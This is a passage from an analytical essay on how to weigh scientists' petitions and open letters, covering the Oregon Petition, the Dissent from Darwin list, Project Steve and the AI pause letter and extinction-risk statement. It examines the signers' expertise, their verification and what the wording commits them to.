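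The result depends on who went into the two groups. *Skeptical Authors on Climate Science*, a web page that marks the sources of the sceptics' names, lists a 1992 statement with 46 signers, the 1995 Leipzig Declaration (80 scientists and 25 weathermen), several open letters to Canadian prime ministers, and the interviewees of a 2007 television film. Many of the convinced had contributed to an IPCC report, and the panel had chosen them largely for their research. A comparison of IPCC contributors with weathermen was likely to favour the contributors, so the gap between the groups' average records proves little. The rankings of the most published researchers are harder to dismiss, because a sceptic with 300 papers would have appeared near the top whichever statement he had signed. Still, neither group is a random sample of climate scientists.

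In a letter to the journal, Lawrence Bodenstein objected that a scientist who has spent a career on a subject is an expert even if others publish more, and that the larger side in a dispute will score higher because its members cite one another. The second point is Goldman's worry about the guru and his followers. Bodenstein's objection has more force against citation counts than against counts of papers, and it doesn't explain why so many of the sceptics had published so little on the climate.

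### Two eminent lists that disagree

Checking signatories' publication records led to the right answer about warming, but it doesn't always settle a dispute. In October 2020, two groups of scientists published opposing statements on how to handle COVID-19. The Great Barrington Declaration proposed that people at low risk return to normal life and build up immunity through infection while governments protected the vulnerable. The John Snow Memorandum, published in The Lancet, called this approach a dangerous fallacy.

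John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, compared the key signers of the declaration and the memorandum in BMJ Open in 2022. He counted scientists as top-cited if they were in about the top 2% of their field, either over their careers or in 2019 alone. By this measure, 21 of the declaration's 47 key signers (45%) and 15 of the memorandum's 34 (44%) were top-cited, so a reader who wanted to follow the more distinguished list would have had almost no basis for choosing.

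Ioannidis concluded that both lists included many outstanding scientists, and suggested that the memorandum's view seemed dominant partly because its signers had far more followers on social media. The counts support the first point, but they aren't evidence of how common either view was among experts, because each sponsor had picked its signers. Ioannidis was not a neutral observer, since he had published on COVID-19 with Jay Bhattacharya, one of the declaration's three authors, but anyone with access to a citation database can check his figures.

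The signers came from 30 scientific fields, and Ioannidis compared each of them only with people in the same field. His measure therefore shows that they were eminent in their own fields, but not that those fields were relevant. The relevant field is also hard to identify when a claim spans several, as this one did. An epidemiologist can estimate how many people would be infected under a policy, but whether to close schools also depends on education, economics and how much risk people will accept.

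### Who is an expert on extinction?

This problem is severe for the AI statements. Of the first 50 names on the Center for AI Safety's list, 29 (58%) are under "AI Scientists" and 21 are under "Other Notable Figures". Many of the best-known people are near the top, so the proportion further down may differ. The labels are also rather arbitrary. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, is under "Other Notable Figures", as is Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. There is no comparable percentage for the pause letter.

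The 58% figure is about as good as Project Steve's only at face value. Biology is plainly the relevant field for a claim about evolution, whereas a forecast of extinction depends on several questions: how capable AI systems will become, whether developers will be able to control them, what companies and armies will do with them, and whether any resulting disaster could kill everyone. Machine-learning researchers are the obvious people to ask about the first two.

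There is a good case for giving their opinions weight on the whole forecast. They know how developers train these systems and how little anyone understands about what goes on inside them. If the idea of losing control of an AI system rested on a technical mistake, they would be the people most likely to notice. Some also have a record of foresight. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio worked on neural networks for decades when most of their colleagues thought the approach had little future, and almost all of today's leading systems use neural networks.

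The case against is that knowing how to build a machine is different from knowing what the world will do with it. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. AI systems did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals went on hiring radiologists, whose work involves much more than reading scans. Forecasting skill also seems to require practice with feedback, which nobody can get on predictions of extinction. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that 284 specialists on politics and economics had predicted events in their own areas hardly better than well-informed outsiders. Machine learning is a more exact subject than politics, but a forecast of extinction depends a good deal on politics.

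The builders of AI also disagree among themselves. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same body of work, and he has dismissed fears of extinction from AI as far-fetched. The three are about equal on any measure of field relevance, so a reader can't use it to decide which of them to believe.

AI safety researchers are another possible group of experts, and they have studied the question most directly. But people who think the danger is imaginary seldom make a career of preventing it. Agreement among safety researchers therefore partly reflects who joined the field, much as agreement among theologians that God exists partly reflects who studies theology. This selection doesn't make the safety researchers wrong, just as it didn't make virologists wrong when they warned about pandemics before 2020.

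Forecasters have the opposite strengths. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, to debate the risks to humanity for several months. The median AI specialist ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. The debate hardly changed either group's forecasts. A good record on questions that resolve within a year or two may not carry over to forecasts about 2100, and the superforecasters have not done especially well on AI so far. Both groups gave less than a 10% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave the lower figure. In July 2025, two laboratories announced that their systems had reached that standard.

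Some signatories study other kinds of catastrophe. The "Other Notable Figures" include Christine Parthemore, who runs a centre on strategic weapons; Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs; and Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for his research on nuclear winter. The statement compares the risk from AI with nuclear war, which these three know much more about than most machine-learning researchers do, so the Center's labels reverse the experts and non-experts on that part of the comparison.

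No single field covers the forecast, but the builders' signatures are still good evidence that the danger isn't technically absurd, since many of the people best placed to spot an absurdity signed the warning. The signatures are much weaker evidence of how likely the danger is. The statement doesn't give a probability, so a reader loses little by using it only to rule out absurdity.

### Removing names and scoring lists

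Checking signatories' fields is more useful for removing names from a list than for scoring the list. Robinson could raise the Oregon Petition's share of climatologists from 0.1% to 100% by removing the other 31,448 signatories, but this would add no evidence about the climate. Nor do the engineers who signed make the 39 climatologists any less expert. A low share does show that the headline total is inflated, badly so in the Oregon Petition's case, and that is a reason to distrust the sponsor's use of it.

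The test ranks the three settled lists correctly, with Project Steve first, the Dissent list second and the Oregon Petition last. But there is no natural pass mark. If most signers had to work in the field, Project Steve would have passed by four percentage points in 2006, and it might have failed under a stricter definition of an evolutionary biologist. The Dissent list is a harder case because hundreds of its signers are scientists with relevant degrees or posts. Those who doubt that natural selection is a major cause of life's complexity are wrong, but a lay reader couldn't tell that from their qualifications.

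## Are the names real, and do the people still agree?

Sorting signers by field assumes that they exist, hold the degrees they claimed and really signed. Verification means checking those three things. Sponsors often cite a list for many years after people signed it, so whether the signers still agree with the text also matters.

### The Spice Girl on the Oregon Petition

The Oregon Petition had about 15,000 signatures in spring 1998, when environmental groups went through the names and questioned dozens of them. According to The Seattle Times' *Jokers Add Fake Names To Warming Petition* (1998), an abridged Associated Press report, these included Perry S. Mason (a fictional lawyer), Michael J. Fox (an actor), John C. Grisham (a novelist) and Robert C. Byrd (a senator). Geri Halliwell of the Spice Girls, a British pop group, was listed twice, as "Dr. Geri Halliwell" and "Dr. Halliwell". Robinson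 said pranksters had duped him. The form he received gave Halliwell a degree in microbiology and a home in Boston. He admitted that his group had made little attempt to check credentials, and said that with thousands of signatures coming in "there's no way of filtering out a fake".

Some of the suspicious names were probably genuine. In *Explanation* (2007), a statement that survives on a blog, the organisers said they had removed Halliwell, but that Perry Mason and Robert Byrd were actual signers and Mason had a PhD in chemistry. This is believable, because neither name is rare. Media Matters (2006), a group that monitors conservative media, quotes a longer version of the agency's report, which adds three army surgeons from the television comedy *M\*A\*S\*H*: Burns, Honeycutt and Pierce. Three surgeons from one programme look like a joke, but all three surnames are real, and a reader could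 not tell from the list whether the signers were. Nobody would have noticed a prankster who signed as Robert Miller, so the number of comic names is a poor estimate of the number of false ones.

The organisers later accepted signatures only by post, to limit fraud, but kept older ones submitted through the web. The rule makes it tedious to add hundreds of false names, but it would not have stopped the false Dr Halliwell, whose signature came on a form that Robinson had mailed out. Its other benefits depend on who received the forms. According to Whittenberger's *Misleading by Petition*, Robinson mailed packets to people in *American Men and Women of Science*, a directory of researchers, and arranged for them to pass packets on to colleagues. He also supplied anyone who asked through the website, which produced 5% of the returned cards. A card from someone in the directory is reasonable evidence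 of identity if the organisers matched it to the entry, but a card that a colleague passed on is much weaker evidence.

The organisers also stated on their website at one point that they had "independently verified" 17,800 of 19,700 signatures, or 90%, and 95% of the signers with PhDs. People sometimes quote the 95% as if it covered the whole list. If either figure is right, the organisers did have a way to filter out fakes. But Whittenberger points out that they did not describe how they checked anyone. They might have telephoned each signer or merely found a matching name in a directory, and these methods would catch very different errors.

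Robinson's later statements don't inspire much confidence. In May 2008 he told an audience in Washington that a 15-year-old girl had confessed to signing as Halliwell, according to the Washington Examiner's *Spicing up the global warming debate again* (2008). He also said his group was looking into about 1,000 of some 32,000 names, including duplicates and scientists who had died. Janet Raloff covered his press briefing that month in Science News' *When Is a Consensus on Climate Not a Consensus?* and wrote that nobody had checked whether signers had trained in the fields they claimed or still worked in them. Her report and the organisers' claim can both be true if "verified" meant only that a person existed and had some kind of degree.

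### Names without addresses

Outsiders could do little to check the Oregon names because the organisers published them without employers or institutions. Todd Shelly, who looked through the list for Hawaii Reporter, found duplicate entries, companies, and surnames with no initial. The organisers say they have since dealt with the duplicates. They also published the number of signers in each specialty but did not identify them, so a reader who wanted to contact the 39 climatologists would first have to find them among 31,487 names.

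John Tirman, then director of a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, searched the web for 100 signers from Massachusetts. He reports in *of phony petitions and attacks on science* that about 2% had training relevant to climate, about 15% were other scientists or physicians, and another 40% had no scientific credentials. The rest did not turn up, which he thought highly improbable if they existed. He called the petition "clearly a fabrication".

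That conclusion is too strong. The petition required only a bachelor's degree, and a retired engineer who graduated in 1960 could easily have had no online record of the degree, or no online presence at all, by the mid-2000s. Tirman might also have found the wrong person when a name was common. His search shows that readers could not verify most of the names, which is a fair complaint against the organisers, but not how many were false. Gigafact's *Do the 31,000 signatures of the OISM Petition Project invalidate the scientific* (2025) blurs the same distinction when it describes many of the signatures as "fictional or unverifiable", since critics have documented only a few fictional ones.

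### Asking the signers again

*Scientific American* ran a much better check in 2001. It drew 30 signers at random from the 1,400 who claimed climate-related doctorates and tried to contact each one. Tirman quotes the full results, including those for the 19 who did not say they still agreed.

| Result | Signers |
|---|---|
| Still agreed, and was an active climate researcher | 1 |
| Still agreed, and had other relevant expertise | 2 |
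| Still agreed, but had signed after an informal evaluation | 8 |
| Would not sign today | 6 |
| Did not remember the petition | 3 |
| Had died | 1 |
| Did not answer repeated messages | 5 |
| Not identified in any database | 4 |
| **Total** | **30** |

The magazine identified 26 of the 30, or 87%. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 69% to 96%, which is consistent with the organisers' claim to have verified 95% of their PhDs. The other four may also be real, since databases are incomplete. The survey suggests that most of the signers with climate-related doctorates were real people, although Tirman quotes it to support his charge of fabrication.

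Of the 20 people who answered, only 11 still agreed with the petition. Six said they would not sign it again, and three had forgotten it within about three years. The magazine took all these names from the published list, so the organisers were still counting six people who no longer wanted to endorse the text. Even careful checks of names at the time of signing would not have caught this.

The sample also gives a rough estimate of how many of the 1,400 had relevant expertise and still agreed with the petition. Three of the 30 people sampled did, which suggests a total of about 140. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 370. If the true number were below about 30, a sample of this size would include three or more such people less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above about 370, the sample would include three or fewer less than 2.5% of the time.

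*Scientific American* gave a figure of about 200 and called the extrapolation crude. It did not explain its arithmetic, but it may have divided by the 20 people who answered instead of all 30, since 3/20 of 1,400 is 210. Dividing by 20 assumes that the people it could not reach were like those it could. Dividing by 30 assumes that none of the other ten was a supporter with relevant expertise, which probably undercounts such supporters. The choice matters little because the sample is so small that both figures are well inside the interval.

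The magazine's description of these 200 people as "climate researchers" is more doubtful, because only one of the three was active in climate research. One in 30 would give about 47 active researchers, with an interval of roughly 1 to 240. Any of these numbers would show that some qualified people dissented, but all are far below the headline total. Working out what share of climate researchers dissented would also require knowing how many there were altogether.

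The survey covered only signers who claimed a climate-related doctorate. Engineers and physicians had less reason to follow the research, so they may have changed their minds less often. They may also have forgotten the petition more often.

### Real people with misleading affiliations

No hoax signature on the Discovery Institute's Dissent list seems to have become public. Critics did find that the printed affiliation is often the university that awarded the signer's doctorate, not the signer's employer. A simple check of names would miss this, because the signers exist and have doctorates.

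Barbara Forrest, a philosopher, and Glenn Branch, NCSE's deputy director, reported that the Discovery Institute listed Raymond Bohlin under the University of Texas at Dallas and Fazale Rana under Ohio University, although both worked for Christian ministries. They also found Jonathan Wells listed under the University of California, Berkeley, although he worked for the institute itself. Readers would naturally take him for a Berkeley scientist with no connection to the sponsor. In a more extreme case, described in an essay by Steve number 854 on NCSE's list, the institute associated Leonard Loose with the University of Leeds, although he had left in 1935 and had done no research since.

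In other cases the institute gave a signatory's more prestigious affiliation instead of an ordinary one. It described Richard Sternberg as belonging to the Smithsonian's National Museum of Natural History, where he was an unpaid research associate. It described Bernard d'Abrera, who wrote and published books about butterflies, as a visiting scholar at the British Museum. Forrest and Branch think the pattern was deliberate. It is hard to believe that the institute did not know where its own fellow worked, though a single outdated affiliation could be an oversight.

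These affiliations affect how readers judge a signer's independence, though the doctorate is still real and a biologist who works for a ministry may still be a competent biologist. A list of people at thirty universities suggests that doubts arose separately in thirty departments, while a list that named the ministries would suggest a shared religious motive. Leaving the ministries out is a serious distortion because the value of agreement depends heavily on where it came from.

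Project Steve prints a current affiliation for every signer, according to the same essay. The essay's author says this proves they are all practising scientists or science educators, which claims a little too much, because the affiliations still have to be checked. A reader who doubts a particular Steve can do that by writing to the signer's department.

Publishing more detail also exposes a sponsor to more criticism. Critics caught the Discovery Institute's error about Loose because it had printed "Leeds". Robinson printed no comparable detail, so the documented errors on his much longer list are mostly joke entries that anyone could recognise. Judging the two lists by how many errors critics have found would therefore favour the less transparent one.

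Of the more than a thousand people who signed the Dissent list, only one is known to have withdrawn. Robert Davidson, a doctor and retired professor at the University of Washington's medical school, left because he felt misled. He said he had not thought the institute was "about bashing evolution" and was shocked to find that it called evolution a theory in crisis. Other signers accepted common descent but stayed on. Withdrawals are a bad measure of how many people have changed their minds, because most people who stop agreeing with something they signed years ago probably do nothing about it, if they remember it at all. The six Oregon Petition signers who told *Scientific American* that they would not sign again had not removed their names.

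### Checking the AI signatures

FLI had far less time than Robinson to catch false names on the pause letter, because it collected signatures through a web form while the letter was in the news around the world. Within days, reporters noticed that the list included Xi Jinping, China's president, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he had not signed and that he disagreed with the letter's premise. FLI removed false names and kept collecting signatures, but stopped displaying new ones until its staff could catch up on vetting. It also said it had directly verified the people near the top of the list.

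FLI's response was reasonable, and better than saying nothing could be done. But FLI had opened the form before it could check the entries, on a letter that was certain to attract jokers. The distinction between the top of the list and the rest also matters to readers, because FLI's assurance is much stronger for Bengio and Russell, who helped shape the letter, than for the twenty-thousandth signatory.

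The Center for AI Safety said it had verified the signatories of the Statement on AI Risk "through email confirmation or personal contact". An email confirmation shows that someone with access to an address agreed, so it is good evidence if the address belongs to a university department and poor evidence if it is a free account anyone could have opened. Personal contact is better, though readers have to take the Center's word for it. Neither method checks a person's credentials, but a reader can quickly look up those of a well-known professor.

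Fame provides a further check that requires no work from the sponsor. LeCun discovered his false signature and publicly denied it almost at once, and Hinton or Sam Altman would surely have done the same if the Center had invented theirs. A chemist in Ohio whose name appears on the Oregon Petition may never find out. The best-known signatures are therefore reliable on almost any list that has been public for some time, even a carelessly run one, but the reliability of the thousands of obscure names in a large total depends entirely on the sponsor's procedure.

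### False names on a mainstream climate list

If hoax names were a sign that a list's claim is wrong, lists that support mainstream science should have few of them. One list to test this on is the "World Scientists' Warning of a Climate Emergency", which appeared in the journal BioScience in November 2019 with 11,258 signatories from 153 countries. William Ripple, an ecologist at Oregon State University, led the project. The university has no connection with Robinson's institute. Some of the warning's recommendations, such as lowering birth rates, were contentious, but it agreed with mainstream climate science that human activity is heating the planet dangerously.

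According to The Washington Times (2019), a conservative newspaper, the university's forestry college had invited "all scientists" to sign by clicking a button on its website. The signatories included "Mouse, Micky" of the Micky Mouse Institute for the Blind, Albus Dumbledore, the headmaster in the Harry Potter novels, and Araminta Aardvark of the non-existent University of Neasden. After journalists and social media users pointed out the problem, the college removed 34 names, which left 11,224. It said its staff had tried to screen out invalid signatures before publication but missed a few.

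Conservative commentators responded to the Mickey Mouse signature much as environmentalists had responded to the Spice Girl's. One called the warning propaganda, and another joked that Donald Duck must have been unavailable. But the 34 names were only 0.3% of the total, and removing them had no bearing on whether the planet was warming. An editorial in The Washington Times noted that nobody knew whether the hoaxers had wanted to pad the list or to discredit it. If they wanted to discredit it, the false names came from opponents of the claim, and it would make no sense to count them as evidence against it. The same applies to the false names that Robinson blamed on pranksters in 1998.

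Of the four lists whose factual claims are settled, hoaxers got false names onto the Oregon Petition, which was wrong, and the 2019 warning, which was right. They seem to have left alone both the Dissent list, which was wrong, and Project Steve, which was right. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, but they give no sign that false names go with false claims. More likely, sponsors get hoaxed because they invite many thousands of strangers to sign and do little checking. The pause letter's sponsors did the same, so its false names are no reason to think its signers were wrong about AI.

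False names are some evidence of how careful the organiser was, and so of how far to trust a total that only the organiser can audit. Oregon State and FLI quickly found that their screening had failed and acted on it. Robinson's group was still looking into a thousand names ten years after the first embarrassment, and his readers never learned what "verified" meant. But a careful organiser can still present signatories misleadingly, as the Discovery Institute did when it listed its own employee under a prestigious university.

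Verifying the names hardly matters for a large open list. If Robinson had deleted every name he was looking into, he would still have had about 31,000. Even if he had proved all of those genuine, the organiser of a false claim could have found that many supporters. Verification matters far more when the list is short and the number of specialists is known. Suppose again that 30 of the world's 40 specialists, or 75%, have signed a statement. If they stood by it at the same rate as the Oregon signers who answered *Scientific American* (11 out of 20), about 16 would still agree, which is about 41% of the specialists and no longer a majority.

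## What exactly did the signatories agree to?

A list of real, well-qualified signatories can still show very little if the text they signed commits them to very little. If people sign only what they fully agree with, each claim an organiser adds can reduce the number of willing signatories but never increase it, because anyone who accepts the longer text also accepts the shorter one. An organiser who wants a long list therefore has a reason to claim less. For example, if 6,000 of 10,000 chemists accept one claim, 3,000 of them also accept a second, and 1,500 of those accept a third as well, the organiser could collect up to 6,000 signatures for the first claim alone but only 1,500 for all three.

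If 1,500 chemists sign a petition making all three claims, at least 1,500 accept each one, whereas 6,000 signatures on the first claim alone don't show how many accept the other two. But a missing name is harder to interpret on the longer petition, because 4,500 of the 8,500 chemists who don't sign it accept the first claim.

One way to find out how much a text commits people to is to ask what someone could believe and still sign it.

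| List | Every signer agrees that | A signer could still believe that |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon Petition | The US should reject the Kyoto treaty | Human emissions are warming the planet |
| Dissent list | Claims for mutation and selection deserve scepticism | All living things share a common ancestor |
| Project Steve | Natural selection is a major mechanism of evolution | Other mechanisms explain much of life's complexity |
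| Pause letter | Laboratories should pause for at least six months | AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction |
| Statement on AI Risk | Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | The chance of extinction is well under 1% |

### The Oregon packet

One signature on the Oregon Petition covers a policy demand, a prediction about the harm from limiting emissions, a denial of catastrophic warming, and a claim that carbon dioxide benefits plants and animals. The reply card had no boxes for accepting some of these and rejecting others. An engineer who only thought the treaty was too expensive could not sign without also endorsing the claim about plants and animals.

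The denial of catastrophic warming is weaker than it looks, because signers say only that there is no "convincing" evidence of "catastrophic" heating now or in the "foreseeable future". In 1995 the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. A physicist could have accepted that conclusion, expected a few degrees of warming, and still signed the petition because she thought the world would cope.

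The petition's promoters paid little attention to the sentence's qualifiers. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group, quoted the sentence in its newsletter, *Climate Watch Brief* (9 April 1998), and called it an "unequivocal statement" by more than 15,000 scientists. The headline was about rejecting the treaty, so the newsletter presented a view on policy and a view on science as one opinion. Seitz later went further and claimed that the list disproved a consensus on warming. Even if every signer had been a climatologist, the list would have shown only that they doubted there would be a catastrophe.

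Seitz and Robinson made much bolder claims in the rest of the packet. *Global Warming Petition Project* (Jagt, 1998), a post to an internet discussion group, reproduced Seitz's letter and the accompanying paper from the petition's website. Seitz wrote that research data "do not show that human use of hydrocarbons is harmful" and that the treaty would ration energy. He said America especially needed to hear from citizens with the training to evaluate the data, and he offered recipients extra cards for their colleagues. He listed his former post as president of the National Academy of Sciences below his name.

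The paper was an eight-page review by Robinson and three co-authors. They accepted that the greenhouse effect exists but argued that the atmosphere would counteract any added warming. They concluded that rising carbon dioxide had produced "no deleterious effects upon global weather, climate, or temperature" and that predictions of future harm were wrong. A signer who expects moderate warming could agree with the sentence on the card but not with this conclusion.

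"Environmental Effects of Increased Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide," the paper in the petition packet, relied heavily on satellite measurements, which it called the most reliable available. These seemed to show that the lower atmosphere had cooled by about 0.05°C per decade since 1979. In August 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel reported in Nature that the satellites had been losing height, which had produced a false cooling trend, and that correcting for it gave a slight warming. Few recipients could have spotted the error when the packet arrived in April, and everyone who signed because of the satellite record made the same mistake.

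The council of the National Academy of Sciences disowned the packet in its *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (20 April 1998). It was worried about the confusion Seitz's letter had caused, and said that the paper's format was "nearly identical" to that of articles in the Academy's Proceedings. It also contrasted the petition with a study published by the Academy and two sister bodies in 1991 and 1992, which acknowledged considerable uncertainty about warming but recommended action as insurance against unpleasant surprises. This is a good answer to the petition, because doubts about a danger don't by themselves justify doing nothing about it. Signers who rejected the treaty for lack of convincing evidence also needed to believe that waiting was safe.

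The disavowal is also a short list of signatories, and it is more informative than Robinson's. The council printed the names of all 17 members and noted that one had abstained and another had been unable to take part, so the other 15 apparently supported it. Few of them were climate scientists, but they were well placed to say what the Academy had and hadn't published.

F. Sherwood Rowland, the council's foreign secretary and an atmospheric chemist, said researchers had been asking the Academy whether "someone is trying to hoodwink them". Raymond Pierrehumbert, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Chicago, called the presentation "designed to be deceptive". Robinson told the journal Science that he had copied the Proceedings only because it was "a format that scientists like to read". Seitz conceded in 2006 that copying the format had been stupid, but he still saw no reason for the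 Academy's disavowal. In its newsletter of 11 May 1998, the Global Climate Coalition complained that the Academy "fell victim" to activists who wanted to block open discussion. The complaint was odd, because the council had only denied any connection with the petition and pointed to the Academy's own reports, and Robinson went on collecting signatures.

Robinson's motive is hard to establish and matters less than the effect on recipients. A busy chemist who mistook the paper for an Academy publication would have thought he was siding with the Academy, and his signature would have reflected trust in an institution that held the opposite view. Nobody knows how many signers made this mistake. Rowland described enquiries from suspicious recipients, but those who suspected nothing had no reason to write.

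### Doubting Darwin without doubting evolution

The Discovery Institute asked much less of its signers. They only express doubt that mutation and selection can explain life's complexity, and call for a careful look at the evidence, which hardly anyone opposes. They take no position on common descent, human evolution, the age of the Earth or intelligent design. The philosopher Robert Pennock pointed out how narrow this is and concluded that it is not a "radical statement".

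The sentence expressing this doubt is also ambiguous, because it leaves open whether mutation and selection are supposed to account for complexity by themselves. Evolutionary biologists recognise other processes, including genetic drift (chance changes in how common a gene variant is), gene flow between populations, and endosymbiosis, in which one organism lives inside another. Darwin himself described natural selection as the main means of modification but not the only one. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch argued in 2007 that mutation and drift, with little help from selection, had produced much of the complexity of genomes. Someone with his views could accept the Dissent sentence without doubting evolution.

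Forrest and Branch made this objection to the original advertisement. They wrote that scientists with "no doubts about evolution itself" could agree with the text, while lay readers would get the impression that a hundred scientists questioned evolution. Evans found several signers who accepted common descent. He called the statement "very artfully phrased" and suspected the sponsors of creating the confusion on purpose.

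The critics overstate their case a little when they treat the sentence as harmless. Drift may explain untidy genomes, but most biologists think only natural selection could have built an organ as complex and useful as the eye, so a signer who had eyes in mind was rejecting the standard explanation. Critics also can't consistently argue both that a sound biologist could sign the sentence and that signing it shows incompetence.

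On the list's website, the Discovery Institute answers that signers aren't endorsing intelligent design or any other alternative to Darwinism, only the statement as written. It could add that Meyer told the Ohio board about a controversy over *Darwinian* evolution, which is what the statement concerns. This is a fair defence of the signers but a weak defence of the institute, because "Darwinism" can mean either natural selection or evolution in general, and the institute has done little to stop the public from taking it in the second sense. Davidson, the retired professor who withdrew, complained of being misled on this point.

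Project Steve's signers agree to much more definite statements about common ancestry, natural selection and the teaching of intelligent design. A scientist who rejects any one of these statements can't honestly sign. NCSE could include them all because it was hoping for only a hundred names.

The Steves also acknowledge "legitimate debates about the patterns and processes of evolution". A biologist who thinks that drift explains much of life's complexity, but that selection is still a major mechanism, could therefore sign both Project Steve and the Dissent list without contradicting himself. The two sponsors disagree about what else the public should believe.

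For these three petitions, comparing each text with the sponsor's use of it separates sound lists from misleading ones better than checking whether the wording is definite. Project Steve's wording is definite, but so is the Oregon Petition's demand that the United States reject the treaty. NCSE claims that its signers accept evolution, which is what they signed. Seitz and the Discovery Institute used signatures on narrow claims to argue that scientists were divided over much broader ones. Anyone who has the text can make this comparison without any knowledge of biology or climate science.

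### Why people signed the pause letter

The pause letter should have been hard to sign for anyone who objected to a six-month pause or to extensive regulation. Its signers ask for a public and verifiable pause that includes all the key developers, followed by safety rules that outside experts would audit. They also want new regulators, liability for harm that AI causes, and a way to mark AI-generated content. They say developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". The most alarming ideas in the letter are questions, though, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", so a signer doesn't have to predict a catastrophe.

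Some people signed the letter despite objecting to it. In spring 2023 Struckman and Kupiec wrote to the first hundred signers whose email addresses were public, and to nearly all the early signers at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. None of the interviewees had much confidence that the pause would happen, and few said they had signed because they agreed with most of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a researcher at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

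Most had signed to draw attention to the issue. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators, who he thought would make a difference where a thousand signatures wouldn't. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter would give companies cover for being cautious. Their worries also varied. Vardi was concerned about phishing and misinformation and said that doomsday "is not upon us". Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT, was most worried about weapons. James Koppel, a software researcher, did fear for human survival, and argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to build powerful AI.

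Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said of his decision to sign, "You weigh it up." On average, he said, the letter matched what he believed. If many people sign this way, the rule about added claims fails. Suppose a letter makes three demands, and each of 300 people strongly supports one and mildly dislikes the other two. All 300 sign, because the demand they support matters more to them than the two they dislike. If the demands are equally popular, 200 of the signers dislike each one, but removing any of them would lose the 100 people who cared about it. An organiser who expects people to sign this way can get more names by adding demands.

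The pause letter was a less extreme case, because everyone who replied to Struckman and Kupiec agreed that AI development was moving too fast. A reader can probably infer no more than that from an early signature, which gives little support to the more specific claim that experts wanted a six-month pause.

The study was coursework and was not peer reviewed. Only about 26% of the people contacted took part, and people from MIT were overrepresented. The interviews also took place after weeks of public argument about the letter, when some signers may have wanted to play down their agreement with it. The tens of thousands who signed later through the website may have had different reasons. Even so, the interviews show that some of the letter's expert signers rejected much of its text, which readers could not have learned from the list of names.

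### Twenty-two words and a clarification

Two months later, CAIS used a much shorter text, the Statement on AI Risk, which left out the pause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though they hadn't signed the pause letter. This fits the rule, since the statement asked for less. Leaving out the pause probably helped because a pause would have interrupted their companies' work, though critics also accuse them of wanting the publicity.

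The statement doesn't specify how large the risk of extinction is, when the danger might arrive, how it would come about or what anyone should do. A signer who thinks extinction is more likely than not has agreed to the same words as one who puts the chance at 0.1%. Even the second signer may not be exaggerating, since a 0.1% chance of losing all of the roughly eight billion people alive is equivalent to eight million expected deaths, more than the official toll of COVID-19. But a reader who learns only that both signed can't tell whether experts expect a disaster or want to guard against an unlikely one.

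Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed the statement but misread even this one sentence. On 1 June 2023, two days after the statement came out, he published a clarification, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, in which he wrote, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had paid attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered serious risks but not reasons to panic, and had thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". Headlines about extinction in The New York Times and on the BBC surprised him. He admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction" and resolved not to sign group statements in future.

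Schneier's reading is hard to defend grammatically, because the statement presupposes a risk of extinction from AI. His reading is easier to understand given the statement's comparison to pandemics and nuclear war, since most pandemics and most imaginable nuclear wars would leave survivors. Still, a competent man did sign the statement, and he denied what nearly every newspaper took the signers to be saying. One such case doesn't show how common the problem was, and people who signed by mistake may prefer not to say so in public.

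Schneier also quotes Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought that most signatories believed runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would require a significant scientific advance. They inferred that more urgent harms, such as growing inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and companies, deserved more weight, and Schneier agreed. None of them had surveyed the signers, so their claim about what most signers believed was a guess. The sentence is compatible with that guess, since someone could sign it whether they expected the danger in 2028 or in 2128.

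Critics also object that the statement describes no scenario. One signer may fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, and another that nobody will be able to control a very capable system. Strict limits on who may use a model would help with the first danger but do little about the second. A scenario would also give outsiders something to assess. Virologists, for example, could say whether a proposed virus was plausible. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, set out several scenarios in a paper a few weeks later, but signing the statement had not committed anyone to them.

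The omissions make sense given the Center for AI Safety's aim, which was to make concern easier to voice. If the text had described a particular disaster or given a probability, much of the discussion would have been about that. A researcher who feared ridicule in 2023 could point to the sentence and to Hinton's name below it. The vague wording helped with that aim, but it is a serious defect for a reader who wants to know how worried to be.

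### A paper with its reasons attached

In September 2026, five of the statement's signers (Hinton, Bengio, Dawn Song, Eric Horvitz and Andrew Barto) published a paper on the automation of AI research with 17 co-authors, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

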